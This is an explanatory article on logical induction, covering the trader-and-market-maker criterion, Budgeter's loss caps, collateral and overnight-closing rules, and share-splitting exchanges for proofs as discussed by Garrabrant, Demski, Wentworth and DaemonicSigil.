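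A fixed point exists because f is continuous and its values stay between 0 and 1, so its graph must meet the diagonal line f(p) = p. Without continuity, there might be no fixed point. If a trader bought one share below 50 cents and sold one at 50 cents or above, f would jump from 1 to 0 at 50 cents without touching the diagonal, and no price would be a fixed point. With many sentences, each list of prices is a point in a cube with one dimension per sentence. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that every continuous map from such a cube to itself has at least one fixed point.

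In the simplest case with two sentences, A costs p, not-A costs q, and an arbitrageur buys 1 − p − q shares of each, or sells if this number is negative. The adjustment rule then changes the prices from (p, q) to (1 − q, 1 − p). The prices stay the same exactly when p + q = 1, so here too arbitrage determines only their sum.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't show how to find the fixed point, and applying the rule repeatedly may not reach it. In the example with one sentence, the rule changes 50 cents to 70 and 70 cents back to 50. On day n, the market maker instead tries lists of fractions one by one until it finds prices at which the trader would gain at most 2^−n dollars in any world. Prices close enough to a fixed point pass this test, so the search always ends. Over all days together, the trader gains less than $1.

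No efficient trader may be able to exploit a logical inductor's prices, so the algorithm in *Logical Induction* merges all such traders into one. It lists them and adds the kth trader on day k. For every positive whole number b, it includes a copy of that trader whose losses are capped at b dollars and whose trades are weighted by 2^−(k+b). If any single trader could exploit the prices, so could the merged trader, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited and all the other copies together can lose at most $2. But the market maker keeps the merged trader's gains below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices, and they are therefore a logical inductor.

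The weights also limit how often a given inconsistency can occur. The kth trader's copy with budget b has weight 2^−(k+b). The other copies can offset at most $2 of its weighted gains, and the merged trader gains less than $1, so that copy gains less than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. Suppose the trader who buys pairs of A and not-A is twentieth on the list. She never loses money, so a budget of $1 is enough, and her gains stay below 3 · 2^21 dollars, or about $6.3 million. She makes ten cents each day the pair costs 90 cents, so this can happen on almost 63 million days. In any natural list of programs she would appear much later than twentieth, and each further place doubles the limit.

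### Prices on a particular day

The criterion does not constrain prices on any single day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 are set to zero. Traders would profit from the mistake, but only by a finite amount.

The logical induction algorithm produces obviously inconsistent prices every day. On any given day, it gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero. So for all but finitely many sentences A, both A and not-A have a price of zero, even though one of them must be true.

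Sentences that mean the same thing can also have different prices. *Counterfactual Induction*, a forum post about a variant of the algorithm, points out that the original algorithm prices sentences as strings of symbols. "A and B" might cost 40 cents while "B and A" costs 55. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so a trader who buys the first and sells the second gains 15 cents in all of them, and such trades gradually remove the difference. In two other variants, oracle induction and universal induction, the market assigns probabilities directly to worlds, and the price of a sentence is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. Equivalent sentences therefore cost the same from the start.

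There is also no general way to calculate when the price of a theorem will become reliable. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and compute a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. The limiting price of a non-theorem is below $1, so for some small enough margin, its price would fall outside that margin after the computed day. Anyone could then decide whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and for such a price at the same time, since one of the two searches would always succeed. No program can decide this for a theory like Peano arithmetic, so the supposed program cannot exist.

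### Why constant prices fail the test

The forum post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* argues that an efficient trader could exploit any market whose prices never change, even one that used the coherent limiting prices from the first day. No program could run that market, because the sentences priced at $1 would be exactly the theorems, but the definition of exploitation still applies to its prices.

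The argument uses an endless string of zeros and ones about which the theory proves nothing. There are 2^m possibilities for the first m digits, and each gives a sentence of the form "the string begins with …". Exactly one of these sentences is true, so if their constant prices did not add up to $1, a trader could make the same arbitrage profit every day. If the prices do add up to $1, at least one of the sentences costs no more than 1/2^m dollars. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, theories such as Peano arithmetic have undecidable sentences that can represent such a string. A commenter noticed that the post's arithmetical example included some impossible strings and suggested a construction that avoids them.

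The trader works through all these sentences, starting with those about the shortest beginnings. Each day she sells whatever she holds and spends $1 on the next sentence. Prices never move, so she always gets her dollar back and is never more than $1 down. At least one of the sentences about the first ten digits costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. On the day she holds it, she owns at least 1,024 shares, so she is at least $1,023 ahead in a world where the sentence is true. When she reaches the sentences about the first 20 digits, the same method puts her more than $1 million ahead in some world. Her possible gains have no upper bound, so she exploits the market.

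In an actual logical inductor, prices move, so a trader can't count on selling shares she bought yesterday for what she paid. If she lost just one cent a day on average, her losses would grow without limit, so she would no longer exploit the market.

Her strategy against constant prices wins only if the string begins in a particular way, so it isn't arbitrage. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* separates two demands within the criterion. The first is the absence of arbitrage, meaning that no trader can gain without limit in every plausible world. The second, which the post calls Occamian, is that the market must not price any possibility so low that a trader could buy it and gain without limit in some plausible world. Constant limiting prices meet the first demand and do as well as possible at timely learning, since every theorem costs $1 from the first day. They fail only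 the second demand. The post concludes that this demand may be too strong, because it restricts how prices approach the limit even when nothing is wrong with the limit.

The post suggests two ways to weaken it. One is to ignore unlimited gains unless they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability, but this seems unlikely to save the limiting prices. The trader eventually bets on every possible beginning, so she gains without limit in any world where the prices of longer and longer beginnings of the true string shrink toward zero. This happens for strings that look like coin tosses, and the limiting prices give the set of such strings a positive probability.

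The other suggestion is to count a gain as unlimited only if the trader's total in a single world eventually exceeds any given amount and stays above it. The trader in the post would fail this test, since in any one world she is usually down by $1 and only occasionally far ahead. But a commenter sketched another trader who would pass it. She looks for a sequence of sentences A_1, A_2, A_3, ... where a share in the claim that the first n are all true costs at most 1/2^n dollars. She buys one share in each of these claims, for no more than $1 in total. If she finds that she chose a sentence badly, she sells the shares that depend on it and, because prices are constant, gets back what she paid. In a world where all her sentences are true, every share she keeps is worth $1, so her total keeps growing and never falls back.

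## Traders' budgets and debts when a sentence is proved

A trader who sells a share short may owe up to $1 on it, and a proof can make that debt certain. A market that lets traders owe money therefore needs a limit on losses that still holds after the next proof. In the logical induction algorithm, the capped copies of each trader provide this limit. Garrabrant and colleagues call the procedure that produces the copies Budgeter.

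### How a budget shrinks an order

Take a trader with orders T_1, T_2, T_3 and so on, and a budget of b dollars. On day n, Budgeter first checks the past. If the original trader's total was −b or lower on any earlier day, in any world that was plausible on that day, the copy does not trade. Otherwise the copy places the order T_n multiplied by the factor

min over W in PC(D_n) of 1 / max(1, L(W) / M(W)).

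Here L(W) = −W(T_n) is the amount the order would lose in world W, and M(W) = b + W(T_1 + … + T_{n−1}) is the money the trader has left in that world if she started with b dollars. If the order never loses more than she has left, the factor is 1 and the copy trades like the original. If the order would lose twice as much as she has left in some plausible world, the factor is at most one half. The whole order shrinks, including any parts that carry no risk.

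Suppose a share of not-A costs 70 cents, the budget is $30, and the original trader sells 60 shares every day. In a world where not-A is true, the trader receives 70 cents and owes $1, losing 30 cents on each share.

| Day | Original sells | Possible loss on the order | Money left in the worst world | Factor | Copy sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | $18 | $30 | 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | $18 | $12 | 2/3 | 40 |
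| 3 | 60 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

After two days the copy has sold 100 shares, the most that $30 would have allowed under full collateral. The original has sold 120, and her total in worlds where not-A is true is −$36. This is below −$30, so the copy stops on day 3.

The copy never resumes trading, even if the deductive process publishes A on day 3. By then it has $70 from its sales and owes nothing in any plausible world. Demski's credit rule would let a trader in this position spend the $70 and her original $30. Budgeter is stricter because its test includes worlds that were plausible on an earlier day but that a proof has since ruled out. A copy with a budget of $40 has made all the same trades as the original, whose total never fell to −$40, and after the proof it can keep selling not-A at no risk.

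The algorithm therefore includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. A trader who exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so some budget exceeds any loss she takes, and the copy with that budget exploits the market too. The trader who bought a share in "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents every day was down $49.50 before the proof arrived on day 100. Her copy with $50 keeps trading forever. Her copy with $10 buys 20 shares, stops, makes a $10 profit when the sentence is proved, and never trades again.

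A copy's total cannot fall below −b. As long as the copy is still trading, the original's total has stayed above −b in every plausible world, so Budgeter has not shrunk any earlier order and the copy has the same holdings as the original. M(W) is then the money the copy has left in W. If today's order would lose more than M(W) in some world W, the factor is at most M(W)/L(W), so the copy loses at most M(W) in that world.

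The factor also varies continuously with the day's prices, because the money left is fixed before trading starts and the possible loss varies continuously with prices. The market maker can therefore search for a fixed point with budgeted orders as it does with any other orders.

### A market with two dollars to lose

The market maker only ensures that the merged trader gains less than $1 in total. Without budgets, one trader's losses could offset another's gains. Suppose one trader gains 10 cents a day in every plausible world while another, with the same weight, loses 10 cents a day. Together they gain nothing, so the market maker would accept these prices forever, even though the first trader exploits them. If the losing trader has a budget of $5, it stops trading after 50 days. The market maker then has to find prices at which the other trader no longer gains.

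The $2 limit on the copies' combined losses follows from their weights of 2^−(k+b):

Σ_k Σ_b 2^−(k+b) · b = (Σ_k 2^−k) · (Σ_b b · 2^−b) = 1 · 2 = 2 dollars.

The first trader's copies have $1 of this between them, the second's have 50 cents and the third's have 25 cents. Large budgets add very little. For example, the first trader's copy with $30 has a weight of 2^−31, which reduces its budget to about 1.4 millionths of a cent.

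The algorithm can add up the orders from each trader's infinitely many copies with a finite calculation. On day n it considers only n traders, and it can compute a whole number C larger than any loss they could have made so far. Budgets above C have no effect, so all copies of the kth trader with such budgets place the same order, and a single copy with weight 2^−(k+C) can replace them.

### Why a proof cannot make a trader insolvent

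Budgeter checks each order against the worlds that are plausible on the day of the trade. Its guarantee would be of little use if a proof published the next day could push the trader below its limit.

Suppose that the trader's holdings, H, stay the same overnight. Because the published list only grows, a proof can only remove plausible worlds, as under Demski's credit rule. PC(D_{n+1}) is therefore part of PC(D_n), and the smallest total cannot fall:

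min over W in PC(D_{n+1}) of W(H) ≥ min over W in PC(D_n) of W(H),

provided that at least one plausible world remains, which an inconsistent theory does not guarantee. A trader whose total was at least −b in every plausible world before the proof therefore still meets that condition afterwards.

A proof can still leave the trader with less than she hoped for, because the same reasoning shows that it can lower her best possible total but never raise it. Suppose she sells one share in A for 60 cents. She is 60 cents ahead if A is false and 40 cents behind if it is true. A proof of A rules out the better outcome and makes her $1 debt certain. Her budget already allowed for this loss, because her worst-case value had been −40 cents since the sale.

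A proof relating two sentences can also reduce the most a trader could owe before either sentence is decided. Suppose a trader sells one share in A and one in B for 60 cents each. If both are true, she owes $2 and has only $1.20 to pay it with, so her worst-case value is −80 cents. Then the deductive process publishes "A and B are not both true". She can now owe at most $1, so her worst-case value rises to 20 cents.

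The argument requires that the deductive process never withdraw a sentence. Suppose a trader has sold 100 shares in not-A. If the process published A, she could spend the $100 she had reserved to cover those shares. If it then withdrew A, worlds in which not-A is true would become plausible again, and in those worlds she would owe $100 and have nothing to pay it with.

### Debts that stay on the books

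In the logical induction algorithm, a debt never formally ends, because no step pays a winner or collects from a loser. Once a proof of A appears, a share in A counts as $1 in every plausible world. If the market maker bought the share back for $1 in cash, the holder's total would be the same.

If a trader has sold sentence A short, a proof of A makes her debt certain and a refutation reduces it to zero. If A is never proved or refuted, the possible debt continues to count against her worst-case value.

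### Closing every bet overnight

Demski described another arrangement in his exchange with Bunthut. Traders are "forced to sell" their shares at the new day's prices every morning before trading begins. A trader who has sold a share short must likewise buy it back, so no debt lasts longer than a night. As soon as the deductive process publishes a sentence, the market maker sets its price to $1.

Traders can restore their positions after the bets are closed. A trader who owned ten shares receives the new price for each, which is exactly enough to buy ten again. This also works for short sales with full collateral. Suppose the trader with $30 has again sold 100 shares in not-A at 70 cents each and holds $100 in cash.

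| Price of not-A the next morning | Cost of buying back 100 shares | Cash left | Own money needed per new short sale | Shares she can sell again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50¢ | $50 | $50 | 50¢ | 100 |
| 70¢ | $70 | $30 | 30¢ | 100 |
| 80¢ | $80 | $20 | 20¢ | 100 |

If the process publishes A overnight and the market maker sets the price of not-A to zero, she buys the shares back for nothing and keeps the whole $100.

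This arrangement gives her more freedom than leaving the bet open. At a price of 50 cents, she has $50 each morning that she can spend on something else, whereas if the bet were still open, her worst-case value would be zero. The market maker risks nothing by letting her spend the money, because she has already paid off the debt.

In return, her wealth depends on other people's opinions. If she spends $9 on ten shares in B and the next proof makes B look doubtful, their price may fall to 40 cents each, leaving her with $4. A proof can therefore reduce her wealth, but not her worst-case value. Demski also noted that if the traders who dominated yesterday's market don't reinvest, their profits depend on what everyone else is willing to pay today.

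Arbitrage also becomes less certain. A trader who buys A and not-A for 90 cents together gets 90 cents back the next morning if prices stay the same. She gains only when the sum moves closer to $1 or when a proof fixes one of the prices at $1. Under Demski's definition, which fits this arrangement, a trader exploits the market if her total wealth across all days has no upper bound. Garrabrant and colleagues also count gains in plausible worlds that no proof ever confirms. Demski says he has an unpublished proof that the two definitions agree for the logical induction algorithm and for a larger class of "reasonable" logical inductors.

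### A puzzling sentence about 50 cents a day

Demski brought up overnight closing partly to make sense of an example of exploitation in *Logical Induction*. In the example, a trader buys a share in "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents every day. A hypothetical reasoner behind the market must sell at this price and must pay $1 to the holder of a share "if and when" the deductive process publishes the sentence the share is in. According to the paper, if that happens on day t, the reasoner receives 50 cents each day and must pay $1 every day after day t.

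Bunthut asked what happened to the shares bought earlier. If they paid out too, the trader should also collect about $t on day t, which the paper does not mention. Demski was not sure about the sentence either. In his version, the reasoner receives 50 cents for a share and returns it the next morning, so the shares never accumulate and there is no large payment on day t.

His version does not produce endless losses, however. When the proof arrives, the reasoner pays $1 on a share it sold for 50 cents, losing 50 cents once. After that the price is $1, so the trader pays $1 every day and gets it back the next morning. The reasoner loses 50 cents every day, as in the paper, only if the price stays at 50 cents after the proof. With t = 100, the possibilities compare as follows.

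| Version | Before day 100 | On day 100 | Each day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets stay open, price stays at 50¢ | Receives 50¢ a day | Receives 50¢, pays $100 | Receives 50¢, pays $1 |
| Bets close overnight, price rises to $1 | Receives 50¢, returns 50¢ for the previous day's share | Receives $1, returns $1 for the previous day's share | Receives $1, returns $1 |
| Bets close overnight, price stays at 50¢ | Receives 50¢, returns 50¢ for the previous day's share | Receives 50¢, returns $1 for the previous day's share | Receives 50¢, returns $1 |

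The paper's description fits bets that are closed overnight at a constant price of 50 cents. It also fits bets that stay open, if the description just omits the $100 due on day 100. The formal definition of exploitation is the same under either reading, because it adds up the value of all the trader's orders without reference to payments.

### A dollar of collateral for each share

Two 2025 posts by Demski, *Market Logic II* and the one it continues, describe a market with stricter rules for short sales. He wanted a market with no logic built into it, so its goods can be anything with a price between $0 and $1, not just sentences. A trader who has sold g shares short must keep at least g dollars in cash, enough to buy them back even if the price rises to $1. Nobody may spend more cash than they have, and the market maker takes no risk of its own.

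In Demski's example, Alice has 70 cents to invest in a good G and Bob has 30 cents to bet against it. The market maker sets the price at 70 cents, and Alice buys one share. If the price then rose to $1 and she sold the share back, the market maker would lose 30 cents. To avoid this loss, the market maker pays Bob 70 cents to take on an anti-share, a debt equal to the value of one share. Bob now has $1 in cash, exactly the collateral he needs.

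| Later price of G | Value of Alice's share | Bob's cash minus his debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1 | $1 |
| 50¢ | 50¢ | 50¢ | $1 |
| 70¢ | 70¢ | 30¢ | $1 |
| $1 | $1 | 0 | $1 |

If the price falls to 50 cents, Bob can pay 50 cents to get rid of the anti-share and come out 20 cents ahead. The market maker loses this 20 cents to Bob but gains the same amount from Alice, who paid 70 cents for a share now worth 50.

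Alice's and Bob's orders balance only at a price of 70 cents, which is also Alice's fraction of their combined money. At a price of p dollars, Alice can afford 0.70/p shares. Bob has to add 1 − p dollars of his own for each share he sells, so he can sell 0.30/(1 − p). At 60 cents, Alice would buy 1.17 shares and Bob would sell 0.75. At 70 cents, she would buy one share and he would sell one. At 80 cents, she would buy 0.88 and he would sell 1.5.

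Once Bob has set the dollar aside, his debt works like an asset. He has spent 30 cents on a position worth $1 minus the value of G, so the most he can lose is 30 cents. *Market Logic II* treats a short sale as a contract with this payoff.

The collateral rule has a drawback: it ignores logical connections between debts. Suppose A costs 70 cents and not-A costs 60. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.30 and owes $1 in every plausible world, so under the worst-case rule she is 30 cents ahead and can keep selling. The collateral rule requires her to set aside $2 for each pair, including 70 cents of her own. If she starts with $70, she must stop after 100 pairs, even if the prices have not changed.

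### Fixing the value of a good

Nobody asks a short seller in Demski's market to pay her debt. The market maker records the debt as a negative holding and refuses any trade that would use up her collateral. Demski imagines a trader objecting that this values every short sale at its worst possible outcome. The market maker replies that the trader can buy the good back whenever she wants credit for her position's actual value.

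A debt gets a definite value when someone outside the market fixes the value of the good. The market maker must then keep that price forever, as if a government had imposed it. Demski compares this to the arrival of evidence in logical induction. Suppose the value of gold is fixed at 20 cents a share. If the rules require traders to close their positions at once, Alice gives up her half share for 10 cents. Bob, who has a quarter of an anti-share, pays 5 cents and can again use the other 20 cents of his collateral.

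Demski adds that the market doesn't need to force Alice and Bob to close their positions. The price will never change again, so they get the same result whenever they close them. A sufficiently rich trader could make the external decision unnecessary by buying whenever gold fell below 20 cents and selling whenever it rose above that. Demski treats outside evidence as a way to model such a trader's influence.

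A proof of a logical sentence A would fix A's value at $1. Whether this helps a trader who has sold not-A short depends on how the market defines not-A. If not-A is a contract that pays $1 minus the value of A, it is now worth zero, and she can close her position without paying anything. If the market lists not-A as a separate good, fixing A's value doesn't directly affect it. Bunthut's problem then returns, and her collateral stays locked up until not-A also gets a fixed value or its price falls.

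### A trader on the other side of every bet

Alice's share and Bob's anti-share cancel out, so the market maker never pays for either with its own money. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* has no trader in Bob's role. The market maker fills the merged trader's orders itself and chooses prices that keep its losses below $1. A commenter pointed this out under John Wentworth's post *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (2019), which shows how to add the missing trader.

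Wentworth starts with a sequence of prices that a trader T cannot exploit. T trades under a budget, and another trader, M, places the opposite order every day. If T buys three shares, M sells three, so their orders balance. This alone proves very little, because M could do the same at any prices if it had unlimited money. M therefore also needs a budget, which it must never exhaust.

M's total in any world is the negative of T's budgeted total, so M loses most in the world where T gains most. There are two cases:

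- T's losses reach her budget on some day. Budgeter then stops her, and the finite number of shares she has traded can gain only a limited amount.
- T's losses never reach her budget. Budgeter then leaves her orders alone, and because her losses are limited and she does not exploit the prices, her gains must be limited too.

In both cases M's losses have a limit. If M's budget is larger than that limit, Budgeter never shrinks M's orders, and M never goes broke.

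Exploitable prices fail this test. If "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents forever and T buys one share a day, M has to sell it to her and loses 50 cents each time. With a budget of $1,000, M runs out of money on day 2,000. After that, nobody can sell T a share for 50 cents, so the market can no longer produce that price.

The argument shows that the market maker can set the given prices, but not that it must. If M takes the opposite of T's order at every possible price, their orders balance at all of those prices, so the market maker could have set different ones.

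To include every efficient trader, Wentworth adds up their budgeted orders and lets M take the opposite of the sum. This works easily for the logical induction algorithm's prices, because the merged trader gains less than $1 in total in any world, so a budget of $1 is enough for M. The merged trader can lose at most $2. A market whose traders start with $3 between them can therefore reproduce the algorithm's prices forever without leaving the market maker any debts.

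For other logical inductors, the last step needs more care because M's losses depend on how much the traders can gain. Wentworth writes that the argument works for infinitely many traders as long as their total budget is finite, but a budget only limits what they can lose. If the kth trader could gain up to 4^k dollars and had a weight of 2^−k, the weighted limits would be $2, $4, $8 and so on, and no finite budget would be sure to cover them all. If each trader's weight is also divided by the most she can gain, the limits add up to no more than $1. These smaller weights exist for any logical inductor, though there may be no program that can compute them.

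With weights chosen this way, every logical inductor has the same prices as some market that contains all efficient traders and one trader who bets against their combined order. Wentworth notes that a logical inductor doesn't have to simulate such a market to find its prices.

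## Markets that let traders convert one share into another

Logical induction and Demski's credit rule both credit a trader for holding one share in A and one in not-A by valuing her holdings in every plausible world. Under a more direct rule, the market maker would buy the pair back from her for $1 in cash at any time.

Demski attributes a rule like this to an earlier draft of *Logical Induction*. In his example, a share of S costs 50 cents and a share of not-S costs 45. A trader buys a fifth of a share of S for 10 cents and a fifth of a share of not-S for 9 cents, and the market maker redeems the two together for 20 cents. The trader gains a cent immediately and can use the 20 cents to repeat the trade.

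The trader with $100 who found A at 60 cents and not-A at 30 would buy 111.11 pairs, exchange them for $111.11 and spend that on more pairs. Her cash grows as fast as her worst-case value did under the credit rule, but she has no open bets and owes nothing. The market maker only has to check that one sentence is the other with a "not" in front, so it doesn't have to list worlds.

The exchange can afford these payments if someone pays it $1 for each new pair of shares. Real exchanges already work this way. According to the lecture notes *CS269I*, a trader on the Iowa Electronic Markets can always pay $1 for a set containing one share in each possible outcome of an event. If she thinks one of the shares is overpriced, she can sell it and keep the rest.

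Traders can also correct prices that add up to more than $1 by creating pairs and selling them. When A cost 70 cents and not-A cost 60, the collateral rule limited a trader with $70 to 100 pairs. If she can create pairs for $1 each, she can make 70 and sell them for $91, then make 91 more and sell those for $118.30, and continue for as long as the prices last.

### Share splitting

Demski notes that "and" and "or" can have similar rules. The forum member DaemonicSigil proposed one, called logical share splitting, in *Are mathematicians just not trying hard enough?* (2023). A trader may exchange a share in A and a share in B for a share in "A and B" and a share in "A or B", or the reverse. The exchange never changes the total value of the shares.

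| Case | Share in A | Share in B | Share in "A and B" | Share in "A or B" | Either pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Only A true | $1 | 0 | 0 | $1 | $1 |
| Only B true | 0 | $1 | 0 | $1 | $1 |
| Neither true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging over the four cases gives a law of probability:

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

Suppose prices break this law, with A at 60 cents, B at 50, "A and B" at 30 and "A or B" at 70. A trader can buy one share of "A and B" and one of "A or B" for $1, exchange them for one share of A and one of B, and sell those for $1.10.

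DaemonicSigil's market needs only a few more rules. The market maker buys and sells shares in True, a sentence that always holds, for $1, and gives away shares in False. It also lets traders exchange a share in one sentence for a share in another if the two can be proved equivalent in a single logical step. A trader who can prove A makes one exchange for each step of the proof until her share in A becomes a share in True, which she sells to the market maker for $1.

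The rule for creating pairs follows from these:

1. The trader buys a share in True for $1 and takes a free share in False.
2. "A or not-A" is equivalent to True, and "A and not-A" is equivalent to False, so she exchanges her two shares for shares in those sentences.
3. She applies share splitting in reverse and receives a share in A and a share in not-A.

Running the same steps backwards turns the pair into $1, which is the rule in Demski's example.

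Several earlier cases have different outcomes in this market. For example, if someone has proved "A or B" while A costs 20 cents and B costs 30, a trader no longer needs credit to profit. She buys one share of each for 50 cents and converts the pair into one share of "A or B" and one of "A and B". She then redeems the first for $1 and keeps the second.

If A implies B, but a share in A costs 60 cents and a share in B costs 45, a trader who can prove the implication herself no longer has to wait for the published list. She buys a share in B and takes a free share in False. Her B share is equivalent to one in "A, or else B and not-A". The two halves contradict each other, so she can exchange her two shares for one in A and one in "B and not-A". She sells the A share for 60 cents, which leaves her 15 cents ahead with nothing owed, and keeps the other share, which pays $1 if B is true and A is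 false.

Conversion also solves Bunthut's problem. Once a trader has a proof of A, she can turn shares in False, which are free, into shares in not-A, and sell as many as anyone will buy at 70 cents.

DaemonicSigil also argues that the rules are complete, meaning they can turn any collection of shares into any other that is worth the same in every case. Suppose X is true in exactly three cases, P, Q and R. A share in X is equivalent to a share in "P or Q or R". No two cases hold together, so a free share in False is equivalent to one in "P and (Q or R)". A trader can exchange these two shares for a share in P and a share in "Q or R", then repeat the process to separate Q from R. Traders can break down any collection into single-case shares this way and, because every step is reversible, reassemble them into the other collection. The number of cases doubles with each new sentence, though,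 so large conversions may take a very long time.

The same rules can reduce the money a trader needs for conditional bets. Suppose she wants to bet $100 on A if the Riemann hypothesis (R) is true and $100 on B if it is false. Many prediction markets would take $200 and eventually return one of the stakes. Under these rules, she spends $100 on 100 pairs of R and not-R shares. She then exchanges the R shares for shares in "A and R", and the not-R shares for shares in "B and not-R", at whatever rates other traders offer. The price of an "A and R" share, measured in R shares, is the market's conditional probability of A given R.

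### Two traders with half a proof each

DaemonicSigil wanted a better way to buy mathematical results than a prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling the Riemann hypothesis, but the whole sum goes to whoever completes the solution. Someone who proves a difficult intermediate step has a reason to hide it, since publishing it would help a competitor win the prize. In a market, that person could profit from the intermediate step alone.

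Suppose a share in B costs 60 cents. Alice can prove A, and Bob can prove that A implies B, but neither can prove B alone. Alice converts free shares in False into shares in not-A and sells them to Bob for 20 cents each. Bob pairs each one with a share in B, so each pair costs him 80 cents. He then converts the pair into a share in "not-A or B" and a share in "not-A and B". The first is equivalent to "A implies B", which Bob can prove, so he redeems it for $1.

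Each of them gains 20 cents. Together they gain 40 cents, the difference between the price of B and the dollar it is worth. That money comes from whoever sold B for 60 cents.

Bob doesn't have to trust Alice. His share in "A implies B" pays $1 even if she was only guessing about A, and if she guessed wrong and B is true, his leftover share pays another dollar. Alice doesn't have to know why Bob wants not-A either. They could also have proved B by passing shares back and forth and attaching their lemmas as they went, but then each would have needed to know what the other was doing.

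DaemonicSigil credits the basic idea to John Wentworth. In Wentworth's scheme, prices are inverted, so a contract on a sentence is worth nothing if the sentence is true and $1 if it is false. Anyone can create contracts on axioms for free and convert them, one logical step at a time, into contracts on equivalent sentences. A trader with a proof of A can therefore make any number of contracts on A at no cost and sell them as long as their price is above zero. These contracts are the same as Alice's free shares in not-A.

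Wentworth was replying to Demski's post *time travel markets for intellectual accounting*, which asks how a market could give thinkers the credit they deserve. Mathematicians may be 98 percent sure of a conjecture long before anyone proves it. A trader who then finds a proof and has $98 can buy 100 shares and make only $2. Her capital doesn't limit her in Wentworth's market, but the consensus still keeps her profit on each contract small. She has to find people willing to pay 2 cents for a contract that she knows is worthless, and she would have to sell 100,000 of them to earn $2,000.

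Wentworth also hoped that traders who produce proofs could replace the deductive process and its single official list. There could then be several separate markets, and arbitrageurs would keep their prices close together.

### Secret proofs and an exchange that sees them

Alice's income depends on nobody else knowing her proof. Once it is public, anyone can make free shares in not-A, and their price drops to zero. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's 2023 post asked whether traders would have any incentive to publish their proofs, or whether everyone would end up fairly sure of theorems whose only "proof" was a market price.

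DaemonicSigil conceded that this could well happen. A trader could buy shares in a popular conjecture, publish her proof and sell at $1, but keeping the proof secret would usually pay better. The exchange could reveal proofs after 10 or 20 years. Prices might also be useful without proofs. A program that can only tell whether a logic puzzle has a solution can be used to find one. The user fixes the first variable, checks whether the puzzle is still solvable, changes the variable if it isn't, and moves on to the next. DaemonicSigil suggested that a reliable market might help mathematicians find proofs in a similar way, but did not work out how.

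The commenter then asked at what stage a price of 99.9 cents leads to a theorem that anyone can download and check, and DaemonicSigil had no answer. Another reader pointed out that a sponsor who funds such a market learns whether the conjecture is true but may never see the proof, which is an odd result for a scheme meant to improve on mathematical prizes.

The exchange does see the proofs, because it has to check every conversion. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's later post *Logical Share Splitting* (2026) objected that this weakens the idea, since Alice and Bob were supposed to combine their knowledge without a central authority that has both halves. DaemonicSigil agreed and guessed that a decentralized version would need zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to convince someone that a proof exists without showing it.

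### Why the pair defeats a bounty

*Logical Share Splitting* is mainly about another flaw. Suppose a sponsor wants A either proved or disproved and doesn't care which. If she wanted only a proof, she could pay the exchange to issue shares in A alone and sell them cheaply, since nobody could redeem them without a proof. Because she would also accept a disproof, she offers shares in A and not-A at 99 cents for the pair.

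A trader who knows nothing about A can buy the pair for 99 cents and redeem it for $1. This takes no mathematics, so traders will have used up the subsidy long before anyone finishes a proof. If the sponsor charges $1 instead, that profit disappears, but a mathematician who buys the pair, proves A and redeems the pair also earns nothing. She could still profit if A traded at 50 cents, because she would know which share to keep and which to sell. But everyone may already expect A to be true, in which case she would gain almost nothing.

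The 2023 post suggested selling shares in "A is provable" and "not-A is provable". The exchange would not redeem these as a pair, because neither sentence is the negation of the other. But someone might show that a proof of A exists without producing one, and DaemonicSigil later judged that the exchange's logic would become complicated if it had to describe its own proofs.

The newer proposal instead uses intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume the law of excluded middle, the principle that "A or not-A" is true for every sentence A. Redeeming the pair depends on that law. In intuitionistic logic, a proof of "A or not-A" has to contain either a proof of A or a proof of not-A. A trader can still split her pair into a share in "A and not-A", which is worthless, and a share in "A or not-A", but she can't exchange the second for a share in True until she has settled A. The sponsor can therefore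 sell pairs for 80 cents and lose 20 cents on each only if someone has settled A, as the sponsor wanted.

Share splitting still works when A and B can each be provable, refutable or neither, which makes nine cases. One share in A and one in B together pay $1 for each provable sentence. After the exchange, the share in "A and B" pays $1 if both sentences are provable, and the share in "A or B" pays $1 if at least one is. Both pairs of shares pay $2 in one case, $1 in four cases and nothing in the other four.

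The classical version fails this test if shares pay only on proof. When A is undecidable, a share in A and a share in not-A never pay on their own, but the classical rule converts the pair into a share in "A or not-A", which pays $1 at once. *Logical Share Splitting* notes in a footnote that one could call the classical rule invalid for this reason. The exchange doesn't lose money on the conversion, because someone paid $1 when the pair was created.

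### Prices that add up to less than a dollar

In the intuitionistic market, a share in A and a share in not-A can't together cost more than $1 for long, because a trader can make the pair for $1 and sell it. The rules let her exchange a share in one sentence for a share in a stronger sentence (one that implies the original), but not the reverse. Every sentence implies True, so she can exchange a $1 share in True for a share in "A or not-A". She then adds a free share in False and exchanges the two for a share in A and a share in not-A. If the pair sells for $1.30, she makes 30 cents.

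Traders can't correct a combined price below $1 in the same way. A pair at 80 cents is a bargain only for someone who expects a proof or a disproof. If traders know that A is undecidable, both shares should be worth nothing. The missing 20 cents roughly reflects how likely traders think it is that no one will ever settle A, plus the cost of waiting, so it no longer counts as a contradiction. For real-world events that the exchange has promised to settle, the two prices still sum to $1.

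Brian Weatherson's *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* defends degrees of belief of this kind. Its Dutch book argument, in which a bet pays only if its outcome becomes known, supports probabilities based on intuitionistic logic. Demski reports that Sam Eisenstat has privately worked out an intuitionistic form of logical induction, which also doesn't force the prices of a sentence and its negation to add up to $1. Conditioning on "S or not-S" gives back ordinary probabilities.

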